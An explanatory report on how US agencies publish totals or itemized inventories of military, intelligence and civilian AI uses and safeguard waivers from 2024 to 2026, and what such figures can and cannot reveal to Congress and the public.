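# Aggregate Reporting as Oversight of Classified Military and Intelligence AI

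## Who oversees classified AI, and why publish only totals

Aggregate reporting means publishing a total or a rate while withholding the list of items behind it. Governments already report some secret work this way. The US Justice Department, for example, publishes how many foreign-intelligence surveillance orders it obtained in a year without naming the people under surveillance. The same method could cover AI in military and intelligence programs. An agency would state how many high-risk AI systems it runs, or how many times it set aside a safety rule, while keeping the systems themselves secret. An itemized report, by contrast, has a separate entry for each system, program or event.

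Outsiders may be able to judge from a published total, without an itemized list, whether the government uses secret AI lawfully and safely. That depends partly on the total and partly on who else can examine the details behind it.

### AI on classified networks

The US government classifies secret information as confidential, secret or top secret, depending on how much damage officials expect from disclosure. To read a classified document, a person needs a clearance for its level, which the government grants after a background investigation, and a work reason to see that particular document. Special access programs restrict their details beyond the normal rules for their level, so an officer with a top secret clearance may know nothing about them. Officials make these decisions themselves, but AI is starting to be used in the work too. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to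 manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) reported that a Pentagon memo justified the pilot by citing the "dysfunction" of existing classification procedures.

Commercial AI models now run on classified networks. On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon, now styled the War Department, announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX. According to the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, the companies will deploy their models for "lawful operational use" on networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7. Level 6 networks handle secret data, according to the trade publication Breaking Defense (2026), while Level 7 is only a semi-official term. The agreements followed a dispute with Anthropic, until then the military's main supplier of such models, which insisted on contract limits covering mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. By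 September, about 90% of the classified work had moved to other vendors, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, told reporters (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Intelligence agencies also use commercial models. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) collects press reports that the National Security Agency (NSA) scans for exploitable software flaws with models that their makers have not widely released.

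In the May announcement, the War Department also said that more than 1.3 million personnel had used a platform called GenAI.mil, and that in five months they had written tens of millions of prompts and deployed hundreds of thousands of AI agents. By September, Graham (2026) reported a larger figure in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, but the May figure counted everyone who had used the platform since its launch. These totals don't measure AI use on the classified networks that the announcement was about, because GenAI.mil, as Vincent describes it, is an unclassified tool. The announcement gave no usage figure for the classified networks.

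### Who may look

The public sees the least of classified AI. Freedom of information law exempts properly classified records, and civilian agencies' inventories of their AI uses leave out national security systems, the government's term for information systems that serve intelligence, military command, weapons or classified work. Just Security's *Bringing Transparency to National Security Uses of Artificial Intelligence*, written during the Biden administration, argued that such exemptions could hide some of the riskiest uses, including decisions about watchlists and lethal targeting.

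Courts can examine classified evidence behind closed doors, but somebody has to bring a case, and few people can show that a secret program affected them. Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, writes in the Miller Center's *Losing public law values*, an excerpt from her 2025 book, that judges also tend to defer to the executive on national security and often lack familiarity with the technology. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which approves surveillance applications in closed session, does see secret programs routinely, and Deeks expects it to ask the government about any AI involved. Faiza Patel, a director at the Brennan Center for Justice, is less sure in her 2025 review of the book, *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI*, that the judges would demand training data and error rates unless Congress told agencies to supply them.

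The intelligence and armed services committees of Congress have closer access, through secret briefings and the classified annexes of reports, which go only to readers with clearance. But they struggle to know what to ask for and to get the votes to insist on it. *Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that on October 29, 2026, the ranking members of two House committees requested a closed-door briefing on vendor contracts, record-keeping and cybersecurity safeguards for AI in military operations. A ranking member leads the minority party on a committee and generally cannot issue a subpoena alone. Democrats won both chambers five days later, according to *After Good Faith* (Curlee, 2026), so the party whose members requested the briefing will control the committees in the new Congress.

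Inspectors general are watchdogs inside agencies with legal power to examine records and report to the agency's head and to Congress. They come closest to the raw files, though the law limits them in some national security matters. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits agencies on behalf of Congress. In GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, a review dated October 14, 2026, Pentagon officials said the department had reported 378 AI use cases as of February. A use case is one specific purpose for which an agency employs AI. GAO's example is Maven, the flagship project that detects and identifies objects in imagery and video for military commands. A system with that reach may therefore add only one to the count, just as a minor office tool does. The count may also be incomplete, since an earlier GAO review found that the Pentagon's AI inventory left out classified activities.

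Agencies also have their own privacy and civil liberties officers. An October 2024 national security memorandum gave these officers a large role in AI oversight, but Patel writes that they have historically lacked the access and resources for the job. The memorandum also required annual inventories of "high-impact" AI, which roughly means AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that seriously affect rights or safety. Agencies did not have to publish these inventories, and Patel proposed that they release unclassified summaries.

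On June 5, 2026, President Trump replaced the memorandum with a new one, NSPM-11. It places accountability with agency heads and military commanders, according to *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, by Nguyen and Horowitz, two experts at the Council on Foreign Relations. The privacy advocacy group EPIC reports in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the new text has no counterpart to the framework that identified high-impact uses and set minimum safeguards for them. Without a shared category of high-impact AI, two agencies that each publish a total of their risky systems may be counting different things.

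### The double black box

Deeks calls the combined problem a "double black box". The outer box is secrecy, since few people outside the executive branch can see how it makes national security decisions. The inner box is the AI system, because its users, and often its programmers, cannot trace how it arrived at a recommendation. In an essay in Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, Deeks writes that outsiders will find it harder to check the executive, and that officials will not fully understand their own decisions.

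The book excerpt examines the effects on legality, competence and accountability. An agency lawyer may be unable to find out what data a contractor used to train a model, and therefore whether that data was collected without a required warrant. Members of Congress already struggle to understand technically complex programs even when they have access to them. Responsibility can also be hard to assign. After a drone strike that kills civilians, secrecy can prevent observers from learning whether the Defense Department or the CIA carried it out. If an algorithm contributed to the error, the blame might lie with its developers, its trainers or the officer who relied on it.

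One of Deeks's own examples involves no AI. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) once misunderstood how NSA surveillance tools worked and misdescribed them to the surveillance court. Deeks expects such mistakes to become common with neural networks, which seems a fair inference, but the case is also evidence that the outer box of secrecy, along with technical complexity, was causing trouble before AI arrived.

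Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official and one of the two Council on Foreign Relations experts, focuses on the people who use AI rather than on the models. Commanders are responsible for the use of AI, as they are for everything else under their command, and Horowitz sees more continuity than change between the Biden and Trump memoranda on this point. On that view, a model's opacity matters less because officers cannot use it as an excuse. But Horowitz adds that the system works only if the people enforcing it respect institutional checks, which is hard to confirm without access to classified information.

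A published total reveals a little of what agencies keep secret, but not how their AI systems behave. An agency can report how many targeting tools it has without disclosing how often they misidentify targets, which it may not know itself. Patel raises a problem with notifying Congress of AI use that also applies to counting it. Existing reports on covert action or the use of force are designed for separate, identifiable events, but an AI system that supports battlefield command may run continuously. An agency could count the system, its outputs, the decisions it influenced or the hours it ran, and the totals would differ enormously.

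### The argument over totals

The fullest case for publishing counts comes from the surveillance debate of 2013, after Edward Snowden disclosed NSA programs. Kevin Bankston (2013), testifying to a Senate subcommittee for the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, argued in *Statement of Kevin S. Bankston* that public knowledge of how often the government uses a power is itself a check on abuse, and that basic totals would not threaten national security. Investigations are endangered when their targets are tipped off, which a yearly total does not do. Internet companies had for years published the number of ordinary police demands they received, without objection from the Justice Department. Officials' usual reply is the "mosaic" argument that an adversary can combine harmless fragments into a secret, but this argument has more force against small, detailed counts than against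 one national figure.

Totals published every year also show trends. Just Security's *The Intel Community’s Annual Transparency Report Raises More Questions Than It Answers* could report that the number of foreigners under one form of warrantless surveillance had grown 45% since 2013 because the government had released comparable figures each year. Guliani (2018), writing for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) in *4 Things to Be Worried About in the NSA’s New Transparency Report*, says Congress required such figures in a 2015 law to provide a snapshot of how the government used its powers. The ACLU then used them to question the NSA. In VentureBeat's *The NSA admits to spying on 89k targets*, a Google security director praised an earlier release as proof that governments can be open while protecting security. Patel expects that a duty to prepare detailed disclosures would also strengthen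 agencies' internal overseers, who would almost certainly have to help write them. A bare total would strengthen them less, but somebody would still have to collect the records and add them up.

*ODNI Declassifies Data on Frequency of Surveillance* (2014), from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), bluntly criticizes the intelligence agencies' first annual surveillance totals. Readers could not learn from them how many operations rested on false information or how many produced useful intelligence. If the figures had been ten times larger or smaller, the public would have been "none the wiser". FAS also noted that the agencies' report was marked top secret, and that the intelligence director had declassified it three days before the date on its cover. Even totals, then, may reach the public only because one official chooses to release them.

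Bankston was enthusiastic about counting but gave the most damaging example against it. The director of national intelligence had promised to publish the number of people whom the government "targeted" under each surveillance law. For Section 215 of the Patriot Act, the 2012 number would have been about 300, though the government was using Section 215 that year to collect the phone records of nearly everyone in the country. The figure would have been accurate by the government's definition but badly misleading, and Bankston thought such "falsely reassuring" reporting would do more harm than good. The remedy was for phone and internet companies to publish their own numbers, so that anyone could compare them with the government's and demand an explanation for a gap.

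The eight vendors are the obvious candidates to keep a second count for classified AI, but as of July 2026 outsiders could not tell whether their contracts allowed it. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) wrote to the defense secretary that month asking for the contract language. She complained that the Pentagon had given Congress and the public no meaningful details of how it would use or test the tools, and that it had pointed "only to the quantity of employee AI use" as evidence of success. Warren is critical of the administration and has reasons to put this sharply, but the May announcement supports her description. *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026) describes officials using GenAI.mil itself to produce reports for lawmakers.

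### Four questions for any total

Both sides can be right about different numbers. The government counted the same thing each year, so the 45% rise was informative, but the figure of 300 targets would have been misleading because its definition left out the activity that mattered. Four questions help distinguish informative totals from misleading ones, whether they count AI waivers, wiretaps or deaths from air strikes.

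1. **What does the agency count, and who defines it?** "Target", "use case" and "high-impact" each leave room for choice, and the agency with an interest in a low figure often does the choosing.
2. **Who can open the records behind the number?** An inspector general or a cleared auditor may be able to recount a sample. If only the office that produced the total can do so, readers are taking its word.
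3. **What stays invisible?** Some items never enter the count, as classified projects were missing from the Pentagon's early AI inventory. Other facts, such as a model's error rate, do not show up in a count of systems however complete it is.
4. **What happens when the number is bad?** A total might trigger a hearing, a new limit or a cut in funds, or it might trigger nothing. Congress renewed the surveillance power behind that 45% rise for six years without, in Just Security's judgment, any meaningful reform.

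## Public counts of military AI uses and waivers, 2024 to 2026

The Advancing American AI Act, passed in December 2022, requires federal agencies to inventory their AI use cases each year but exempts the Defense Department. Civilian agencies publish spreadsheets with a row for each use. The Pentagon publishes no such list, but in March 2024 the White House began calling for totals on military and intelligence AI. The White House wrote or rewrote the rules four times in just over two years, and the only figure the Pentagon clearly published under them was zero.

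### Totals in place of a list

The rules began with *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024), known as M-24-10, which Shalanda Young, director of the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), signed on March 28, 2024. The memorandum kept the Pentagon's exemption from the inventory but required agencies to "report and release aggregate metrics" each year on AI uses they did not have to list individually. These metrics had to cover the uses in general, the number of them that "impact rights and safety", and their compliance with the memorandum's minimum risk-management practices, such as impact assessments, testing in real-world conditions and monitoring after deployment.

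Readers could have calculated a compliance rate from the number of risky uses and the figures on their compliance. If the Pentagon had reported 60 uses that affect rights or safety, for example, and 45 had met every required practice, readers would have known that a quarter fell short and could have checked a year later whether that share had shrunk. Young did not define the metrics about the uses in general, though a simple count is the obvious reading.

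The condition had a large gap because M-24-10 did not cover AI that is part of a national security system. The totals could include a diagnostic device in a military hospital but not a program that sorts drone footage on a classified network.

OMB's *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024), the detailed instructions it had promised, came out on August 14. It confirmed that the Pentagon had to collect information on its AI uses internally and report aggregate metrics each year "to OMB and publicly". For the ordinary inventories, OMB set a deadline of December 16, 2024, and provided a file format, a web address for posting and an appendix with several dozen fields. The aggregate metrics got only two short paragraphs and a link to an online form. The guidance did not list the figures to report, set a date for the public version or say where to post it.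 It also wrongly referred agencies to the part about waivers and extensions for details, although that part has nothing on metrics. An agency could have filled in the form and published nothing, and outsiders would have struggled to say what was missing.

OMB also required civilian agencies, but not the Pentagon, to justify withholding an AI use from their public inventories. Wanting to hide inefficiency, lawbreaking or embarrassment was not an acceptable justification. The intelligence agencies were exempt from the inventory and did not have to report even totals.

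Under M-24-10, an agency's chief AI officer could waive one or more of the required practices for a particular use if following them would increase the overall risk to people's safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer had to tell OMB within 30 days. By December 1, 2024, every agency, including the Pentagon, also had to publish a summary of each active waiver with its justification.

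### A list for the White House, a total for the public

In October 2024, President Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), which set separate rules for classified AI and gave privacy officers a large role in AI oversight. Its companion document, the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security*, contains the detailed rules. The framework covered AI in national security systems, so that every federal use of AI would fall under either it or M-24-10, but it left AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to Pentagon directive 3000.09.

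The framework's definition of high-impact AI covered rights and safety, as well as significant risks to national security, international norms and democratic values. The framework presumed that some uses met this definition, including identifying people in real time from biometrics alone for military action, labeling someone a known or suspected terrorist, and relying solely on AI to produce finished intelligence analysis. Agencies had to apply a dozen practices to such uses, including a written risk assessment and, where practicable, an independent evaluation.

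Each year, agencies had to send the president's national security adviser an itemized inventory of their high-impact uses, including those running under waivers. The inventory had to cover each use's purpose, benefits and risks, and how the agency was managing the risks. The defense secretary, the director of national intelligence and, "as appropriate", other department heads also had to publish a yearly unclassified report giving only the number of waivers in their organizations and how many were still active.

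The rules were meant to make waivers hard to grant. Only the chief AI officer could sign one, after consulting privacy officers or other relevant officials and recording the reasons for waiving the rules for that system. The permitted reasons resembled those in M-24-10, with "exceptionally grave damage to national security" added. A waiver lasted at most a year but could be renewed. The officer had to notify the department head and the national security adviser within three days.

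The published total would still have been hard to interpret without the number of high-impact uses, which was in the inventory that went only to the White House. A department that reported ten waivers, six of them active, could have been running up to half of its high-impact uses without some safeguard if it had twelve such uses, but only a small share if it had several hundred. The total also would not have shown whether a waiver set aside one of the twelve practices or all of them, or whether a renewal counted as a new waiver.

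In NSM-25, the White House (2024) expected that functions then served by separate, purpose-built tools might increasingly rely on shared, multi-purpose AI. Because a waiver applied to a "specific AI application or component", a single waiver for a shared model could affect dozens of functions. The published total of waivers could therefore fall while more of the department's work ran without the full safeguards.

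Some insiders could have checked the figure. The national security adviser's staff would have held both the inventory and the individual waiver notices, and could have compared them with the published number. Privacy and civil liberties officers had to include every waiver, with its scope and justification, in the yearly reports they already owed under a 2007 law, as far as protecting intelligence sources and methods allowed. Those reports also go to congressional committees. The public would have known that several insiders could check the figure, even though it could not do so itself.

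### The Pentagon's zero

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO), who is also the department's chief AI officer, responded to M-24-10 with the *Statement on DoD's Compliance with M-24-10 and Transparency of AI Use*. The statement is undated, but it describes NSM-25 as "recently released" and mentions a task due "By January 10", so it dates from the last weeks of 2024 or the first days of 2025. The CDAO would not "at present" issue any waivers, and the department had none to report.

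Elsewhere in the statement, the CDAO said the department was still identifying uses that might affect rights or safety. It was "building an initial list" of AI use cases for an internal inventory and developing guidance on how its components should carry out the practices and certify that they had done so. The office planned to verify by January 10 that its approach suited the way the department used AI.

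A waiver exists only if someone has found the AI use, decided that the policy covers it, compared it with the required practices, discovered a gap and asked for permission to continue anyway. If any of these steps doesn't happen, there is no waiver to count, so a count of zero can result from very different situations, such as full compliance or a failure to check.

A count of zero waivers can mean that the agency has identified every covered use and that all of them meet every required practice. An agency in that position could easily show it by publishing the number of covered uses and the number it had certified. Zero can also mean that nobody has checked which systems affect rights or safety, because a system that no office has identified as covered is never considered for a waiver, however badly it performs. Or officials may know about a system, and perhaps that it falls short, but have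 no settled way to certify compliance or apply for a waiver. The system then runs below the standard with no waiver on record, so the count is still zero.

The CDAO's description fits an unfinished search and an unfinished process much better than full compliance. For example, the department was taking part in an interagency effort to bring FDA-approved medical devices "into compliance with M-24-10", which implies that some of them did not yet comply. Those devices might have been running lawfully under an extension, since OMB could give an agency up to one more year to meet the practices for a particular use. The CDAO did not mention extensions. If the Pentagon had any, the zero was true but did not mean that every AI system in operation met the standard.

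The CDAO acknowledged in the statement how much remained to be done, and Congress had not required the department to keep an inventory. The statement reads as a progress report, and quoting its zero alone would be misleading. It also covered only AI outside national security systems, because M-24-10 did not apply to those systems, so it did not show whether anyone had set aside a safeguard for AI on classified networks.

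Nobody outside the Pentagon had an obvious way to test the figure. The same officer was responsible for promoting AI in the department, maintaining the list of uses, deciding on waivers and reporting how many there were. Young had suggested that agencies consider giving their inspector general's office a seat on their AI governance boards, but had not required it.

The statement contained none of the aggregate metrics that M-24-10 required. The CDAO promised updates on the department's AI website, ai.mil, but it is unclear whether these ever included a count of covered uses or a compliance figure. The administration changed ten days after the January 10 deadline, and the new OMB withdrew M-24-10 on April 3, 2025, so the duty to publish the metrics lasted one yearly cycle. Pentagon officials later gave GAO a total of 378 use cases, but that total does not measure compliance.

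It is also unclear whether the defense secretary or the intelligence director ever published a waiver total under the October 2024 framework. Agencies had 180 days, until late April 2025, to start following its practices. High-impact systems needed no waiver before then, so an earlier report would almost certainly have shown another zero. The administration that wrote the framework left office three months before the deadline.

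### What OMB dropped and kept in 2025

Russell Vought, President Trump's budget director, replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). Vought wanted agencies to cut "bureaucratic bottlenecks" and use governance to speed up safe and effective AI. M-25-21 merged rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI into one category, high-impact AI, with seven minimum practices. The Pentagon remained exempt from the inventory, but M-25-21 dropped the requirement that it report aggregate metrics.

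As under M-24-10, an agency must publish a summary of each waiver or state publicly that it has none, so an agency that publishes nothing is visibly in breach. It must also publish a summary whenever an official decides that a use in a presumptively high-impact category, such as AI that drives decisions on pay or promotion, does not meet the definition. Such decisions are an easy way to avoid needing a waiver, so publishing them makes a report of zero waivers more informative. Agencies can still avoid the waiver count through pilot programs. A pilot of limited scale and duration is exempt from the minimum practices if the chief AI officer certifies it, and the officer tracks these certifications but does not have to publish them.

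Vought again left out national security systems, saying that other policies govern them. A footnote cites the Pentagon's responsible AI strategy, the intelligence agencies' ethics principles and Directive 3000.09 as examples. It doesn't mention the October 2024 framework, the only one of these policies with a public waiver total, though the framework was less than six months old and formally still in force. The omission may have been accidental, but it looks more like a sign that the administration didn't intend to build on the framework.

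For the next reporting round, OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) brought back aggregate reporting in a narrower form. An agency must publish how many of the uses it withholds from the public have at least one waived requirement, and how many requirements are waived for each. An agency with three such uses might report "three uses, with one, two and seven requirements waived". A reader would learn that one system was operating without any of the seven minimum practices, which the framework's simple total of waivers would not have shown. The deadline was April 3, 2026.

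This rule also applies to the Pentagon. OMB's table of deadlines exempts both the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies from the inventory, but it exempts only the intelligence agencies from the waiver requirements. That exemption still covers several large Pentagon organizations that are also intelligence agencies, including the NSA. Pentagon lawyers might argue that the department cannot "withhold" a use from an inventory it never had to publish, so the rule on totals doesn't apply. The general rule would then apply, which requires a summary of each waiver rather than only totals.

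By April 3, 2026, the department had to publish a set of summaries, two totals or a notice that it had no waivers. No such posting is known, but a short notice on a departmental web page could easily have gone unnoticed. M-25-21 sets no consequence for failing to post.

| Rules | AI covered | Totals due to the public | Number of risky uses published? |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-24-10 and 2024 guidance | Pentagon AI outside national security systems | Uses affecting rights and safety; compliance with practices | Yes |
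| Framework under NSM-25 | National security systems, including intelligence agencies | Waivers, total and active | No, White House only |
| M-25-21 and 2025 guidance | Pentagon AI outside national security systems | Withheld uses with waivers; requirements waived for each | No |

Only M-24-10 would have given the public both the number of risky uses and the share that met the rules, but it did not cover classified systems. The framework covered them, but without the number of uses, readers could not calculate a rate.

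### The June 2026 memorandum

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ended the framework's yearly waiver totals and its itemized list. In it, President Trump rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance" and gave OMB and the Committee on National Security Systems 90 days, until September 3, 2026, to issue a replacement policy for governing AI in national security systems, "including implementation and reporting requirements". The memorandum has no provision on who should receive the reports.

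The committee sets security standards for the government's classified and military information systems. A companion memorandum from the same month, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026), lays out the committee's structure as part of the cybersecurity governance of those systems. Setting these standards is useful experience for protecting an AI model from theft or tampering, but deciding what the public should learn about waived safeguards is a different task.

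Trump told the drafters to make the policy as consistent as appropriate with the rules for other government systems, and named M-25-21. That could help or hurt public reporting. The drafters could copy the 2025 guidance and require totals of waived practices for every secret use. It would be just as consistent to copy M-25-21's exemptions, which excuse the intelligence agencies from the minimum practices and the Pentagon from the inventory. An agency with no minimum practices has nothing to waive, so it would always report zero waivers.

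A classified annex was due by the same date. As of early December 2026, three months after the deadline, the government had apparently published neither the new policy nor a reporting rule under it, though both may exist. The government could have put the reporting requirements in the annex, in which case the public would not know whether agencies must count their waivers.

NSPM-11 creates a different kind of waiver, which lets an agency keep a vendor it would otherwise have to drop. Waivers under Biden's framework let agencies use AI without a required safeguard. NSPM-11 directs defense and intelligence leaders to end contracts with companies that have repeatedly acted against its policies, one of which is that no company may be able to disable or restrict an AI system that the military depends on. Agency heads may allow exceptions for up to a year, but they must personally report each one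 in writing to the president's science and national security advisers within 30 days. Neither adviser has to publish the number of exceptions.

The administration says it made the change to speed up AI adoption. In NSPM-11, it blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that slowed adoption and kept the most advanced tools from the armed forces, while rivals deployed AI with little regard for civil liberties. Modern Diplomacy's *What Happens When the US Military Puts AI in Charge* (2026) quotes the White House's complaint that NSM-25 "burdened American AI adoption" and calls the complaint's fairness debatable. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift in priority from cautious governance to fast adoption. According to Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026), the White House also wants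 to better protect the systems against foreign theft and manipulation.

According to NSPM-11, public trust in the military depends on an unbroken chain of command, from elected leaders down to the people who carry out a mission. The memorandum makes commanders and agency heads responsible for ensuring that the use of AI respects the Constitution and privacy law, and it forbids unlawful surveillance, censorship and ideological bias. It also promises "rigorous oversight" and gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI systems, with publication "where appropriate". Those methods could be valuable if published, but they would not include the test results.

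EPIC objects that the memorandum gives agencies almost no instruction on how to protect rights. The framework had banned certain uses, such as tracking people solely because they exercised constitutional rights, and the memorandum has no such list. EPIC also criticizes a phrase about the privacy and civil liberties "of American citizens", because the law protects noncitizens in the United States as well. If officials used that phrase to define which AI systems affect rights, counts of those systems might leave out one that wrongly flagged green-card holders.

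The complaint about bureaucracy is partly justified for the practices themselves, but much less so for the totals. A unit in combat may not have time for a risk assessment, an independent evaluation and operator training for every high-impact system. But the framework already required the chief AI officer to keep a central record of waivers, so counting them once a year would have taken very little work. A better objection is that publishing the number gives officials a reason to keep it low, either by refusing waivers that soldiers need or by deciding that a borderline system isn't high-impact. The administration has not publicly made that argument in NSPM-11, which does not discuss the waiver totals.

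### The numbers the Pentagon volunteers

The Pentagon readily publishes how many people use GenAI.mil, its platform for commercial chatbots, though no rule requires it to. GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* reports that the department built the platform for its 3 million personnel and launched it in December 2025. More than 2 million people, or about two in three of those personnel, used it in one week of September 2026. The choice of models has also grown, with a September 1 notice from the Air Force's Personnel Center announcing versions of ChatGPT and Grok alongside Google's Gemini.

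The user figures have a unit that everybody understands and a known population to divide by, and the waiver figures have neither. The difference is partly innocent, because software logs its users automatically, while somebody has to judge whether a use is high-impact. But chief AI officers must already track waivers under M-25-21, so that excuse doesn't apply to them. The user total also measures the faster adoption that the administration has ordered, so a rise is good news for the officials who release it, while a rise in waivers would be awkward for them.

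More users do not necessarily mean more risk, as most of them are probably drafting memos. Under OMB's guidance for 2025, civilian agencies may report 20 everyday uses collectively, including drafting documents, summarizing reports and writing code, but must list any high-impact use separately, even if it runs on the same commercial product. Under the same rules, GenAI.mil would have one entry for the many people who draft memos with it and a separate entry for, say, a command that relies on it to rank soldiers for promotion. The platform's login records would not identify the second kind of use, so someone would have to ask commands how they use its output.

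The user totals may become harder to interpret as the platform spreads. In January 2026 the War Department described it as giving all personnel access to leading models at "Impact Level (IL-5) and above". Level 5 covers sensitive but unclassified data, and the next level up covers data classified as secret. If the department combines users at both levels in one figure, outsiders will not be able to tell how much of the growth is on classified networks.

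## What itemized AI inventories show in the civilian agencies

Under M-24-10 and its successor, M-25-21, civilian agencies publish spreadsheets that show each AI use's purpose, outputs and stage of development, and whether the agency considers it high-impact. Agencies must also report which safeguards they have in place for high-impact uses in full operation.

A single inventory entry can reveal missing safeguards. In January 2026 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) listed Mobile Fortify, a phone app that immigration agents use to compare faces and fingerprints with government records. The department labeled it high-impact and said agents had used it since May 2025, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). Yet Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had not finished an impact assessment, set up a fail-safe or created a way for people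 to contest a match. Journalists had already revealed that agents were using the app, but the entry added the department's own admission that safeguards were missing. A total would have shown only that DHS had 51 active high-impact uses. Mobile Fortify would have counted twice in that number, because ICE and Customs and Border Protection each listed it.

### Following one system through three lists

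Inventories are more useful when readers can compare one year with the next, but this is hard to do. *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (Das, Vashistha and colleagues, 2026) examines the government-wide files for 2023, 2024 and 2025. The files grew from 710 entries to 2,133 and then 3,611, while the number of fields per entry rose from 10 to 62 and then fell to 36.

The entries have no permanent identifier. The 2024 file lacks an identifier column, the other two files use different formats, and 704 of the 2025 entries have no identifier. OMB is partly at fault because its guidance asked for an identifier for each use but let agencies delete the column before publication.

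Das and colleagues therefore had to match entries across years on their own. Within each agency, they first matched entries with the same title, or where one title began with the other. They then scored the remaining pairs on how similar their titles, descriptions and office names were, and an algorithm proposed the best match for each entry. One author reviewed the 186 most plausible pairs for 2024 and 2025 and accepted 170. This process linked 1,332 uses across those two years but only 150 across all three. When comparing answers, the researchers used only questions that agencies had to answer about a system in both years, since a blank means little if the rules no longer require an answer.

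An agency could still defeat this method by renaming and redescribing a system. OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2025) counts 351 uses that affected rights or safety. The researchers could follow 272 of them, and it is unclear what happened to the other 79 or so.

### A total that falls through relabeling

Das and colleagues could follow 272 rights- or safety-impacting uses from 2024 to 2025. Agencies placed 228 of them in the merged high-impact category in 2025 and left out the other 44, about one in six. Agencies no longer had to answer questions about impact assessments, monitoring and appeals for those 44. They also moved 21 uses into the high-impact category that had not been labeled rights- or safety-impacting in 2024.

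| Uses found in both years' files | Number |
|---|---|
| Rights- or safety-impacting in 2024 | 272 |
| Became "presumed high-impact, but not high-impact" | −16 |
| Became "not high-impact" | −28 |
| Became high-impact after being neither in 2024 | +13 |
| Became high-impact after a blank or unclear label in 2024 | +8 |
| High-impact in 2025 | 249 |

Every use in this group appears in both files, so the fall in the total from 272 to 249, or about 8%, came entirely from changes of label. The net change of 23 is the result of 65 such changes. If OMB had published only totals for this group, readers might have concluded that agencies had shut down some risky systems.

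Some of the relabeling was probably right, because agencies may have corrected old mistakes or changed how their staff used a tool. But the new rules don't obviously explain it, since the definitions in both years depended on whether an AI system's output was a "principal basis" for a serious decision. Agencies also explained little. They had to justify labeling a use "presumed high-impact, but not high-impact", which applies to categories that OMB assumes are risky, but they could move a use straight to "not high-impact" without explanation. They gave none for 18 of the 28 uses they moved that way. The Justice Department justified all 32 of its "presumed" entries with the same sentence. One of them was LexisNexis Accurint, a commercial records search, whose outputs the department had described identically in both years.

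Across the whole government, the number of high-impact uses rose from 351 in 2024, by OMB's count, to 445 in 2025, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) accounts for 70 of the extra 94. But high-impact uses fell from 16% to 12% of all uses, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. About a third of that fall came from NASA, which went from 18 listed uses to 425, only one of them high-impact. NASA told FedScoop that its use of AI had not changed much and that it had started to include research projects. The higher count and the lower share are both correct, as is the slight fall in the number of high-impact uses among those that outsiders could follow.

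Even the growth of the whole inventory depends on which 2024 count is used. Using the same 2025 total, Government Executive reported an increase of 105% and FedScoop one of nearly 70%. Government Executive compared that total with an earlier count of 1,757 uses for 2024. FedScoop's figure fits the count of 2,133 that OMB had reached by late January 2025 because it kept adding submissions after its December deadline.

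### Relabeling around a deadline

M-25-21 gave agencies until April 3, 2026 to bring high-impact uses up to standard or stop using them. Some agencies relabeled uses at about that time. The Energy Department had two high-impact uses in operation, both at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and relabeled them as not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. One was Microsoft's Copilot assistant, and the new label may well be right for an office assistant. But the department's total of high-impact uses in operation would have fallen from two to zero whether it relabeled two systems or turned off two dangerous ones.

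The Energy Department also had one of the government's few waivers, for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory. It labeled the tool not high-impact, so the tool should not have needed a waiver. Totals alone would have shown only that the department had one waiver and no high-impact system in operation to which it could apply.

DHS missed the deadline and posted its revised list in July. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) compared the new entries with January's. Customs and Border Protection had downgraded an identity app for travelers without giving a reason and deleted its earlier answers about safeguards. ICE had moved a license plate reader, in operation since September 2025, back to the pilot stage, where a system can be exempt from the minimum safeguards. It had also deleted the reader's safeguard answers,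 all of which had been "in-progress". ICE also disclosed that a translation tool for immigration interviews, listed as pre-deployment in January, had been running since June 2025.

Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology credited DHS with revising the list at all, but he complained that "the file gets thinner" whenever the department decides a system is less risky than it first thought.

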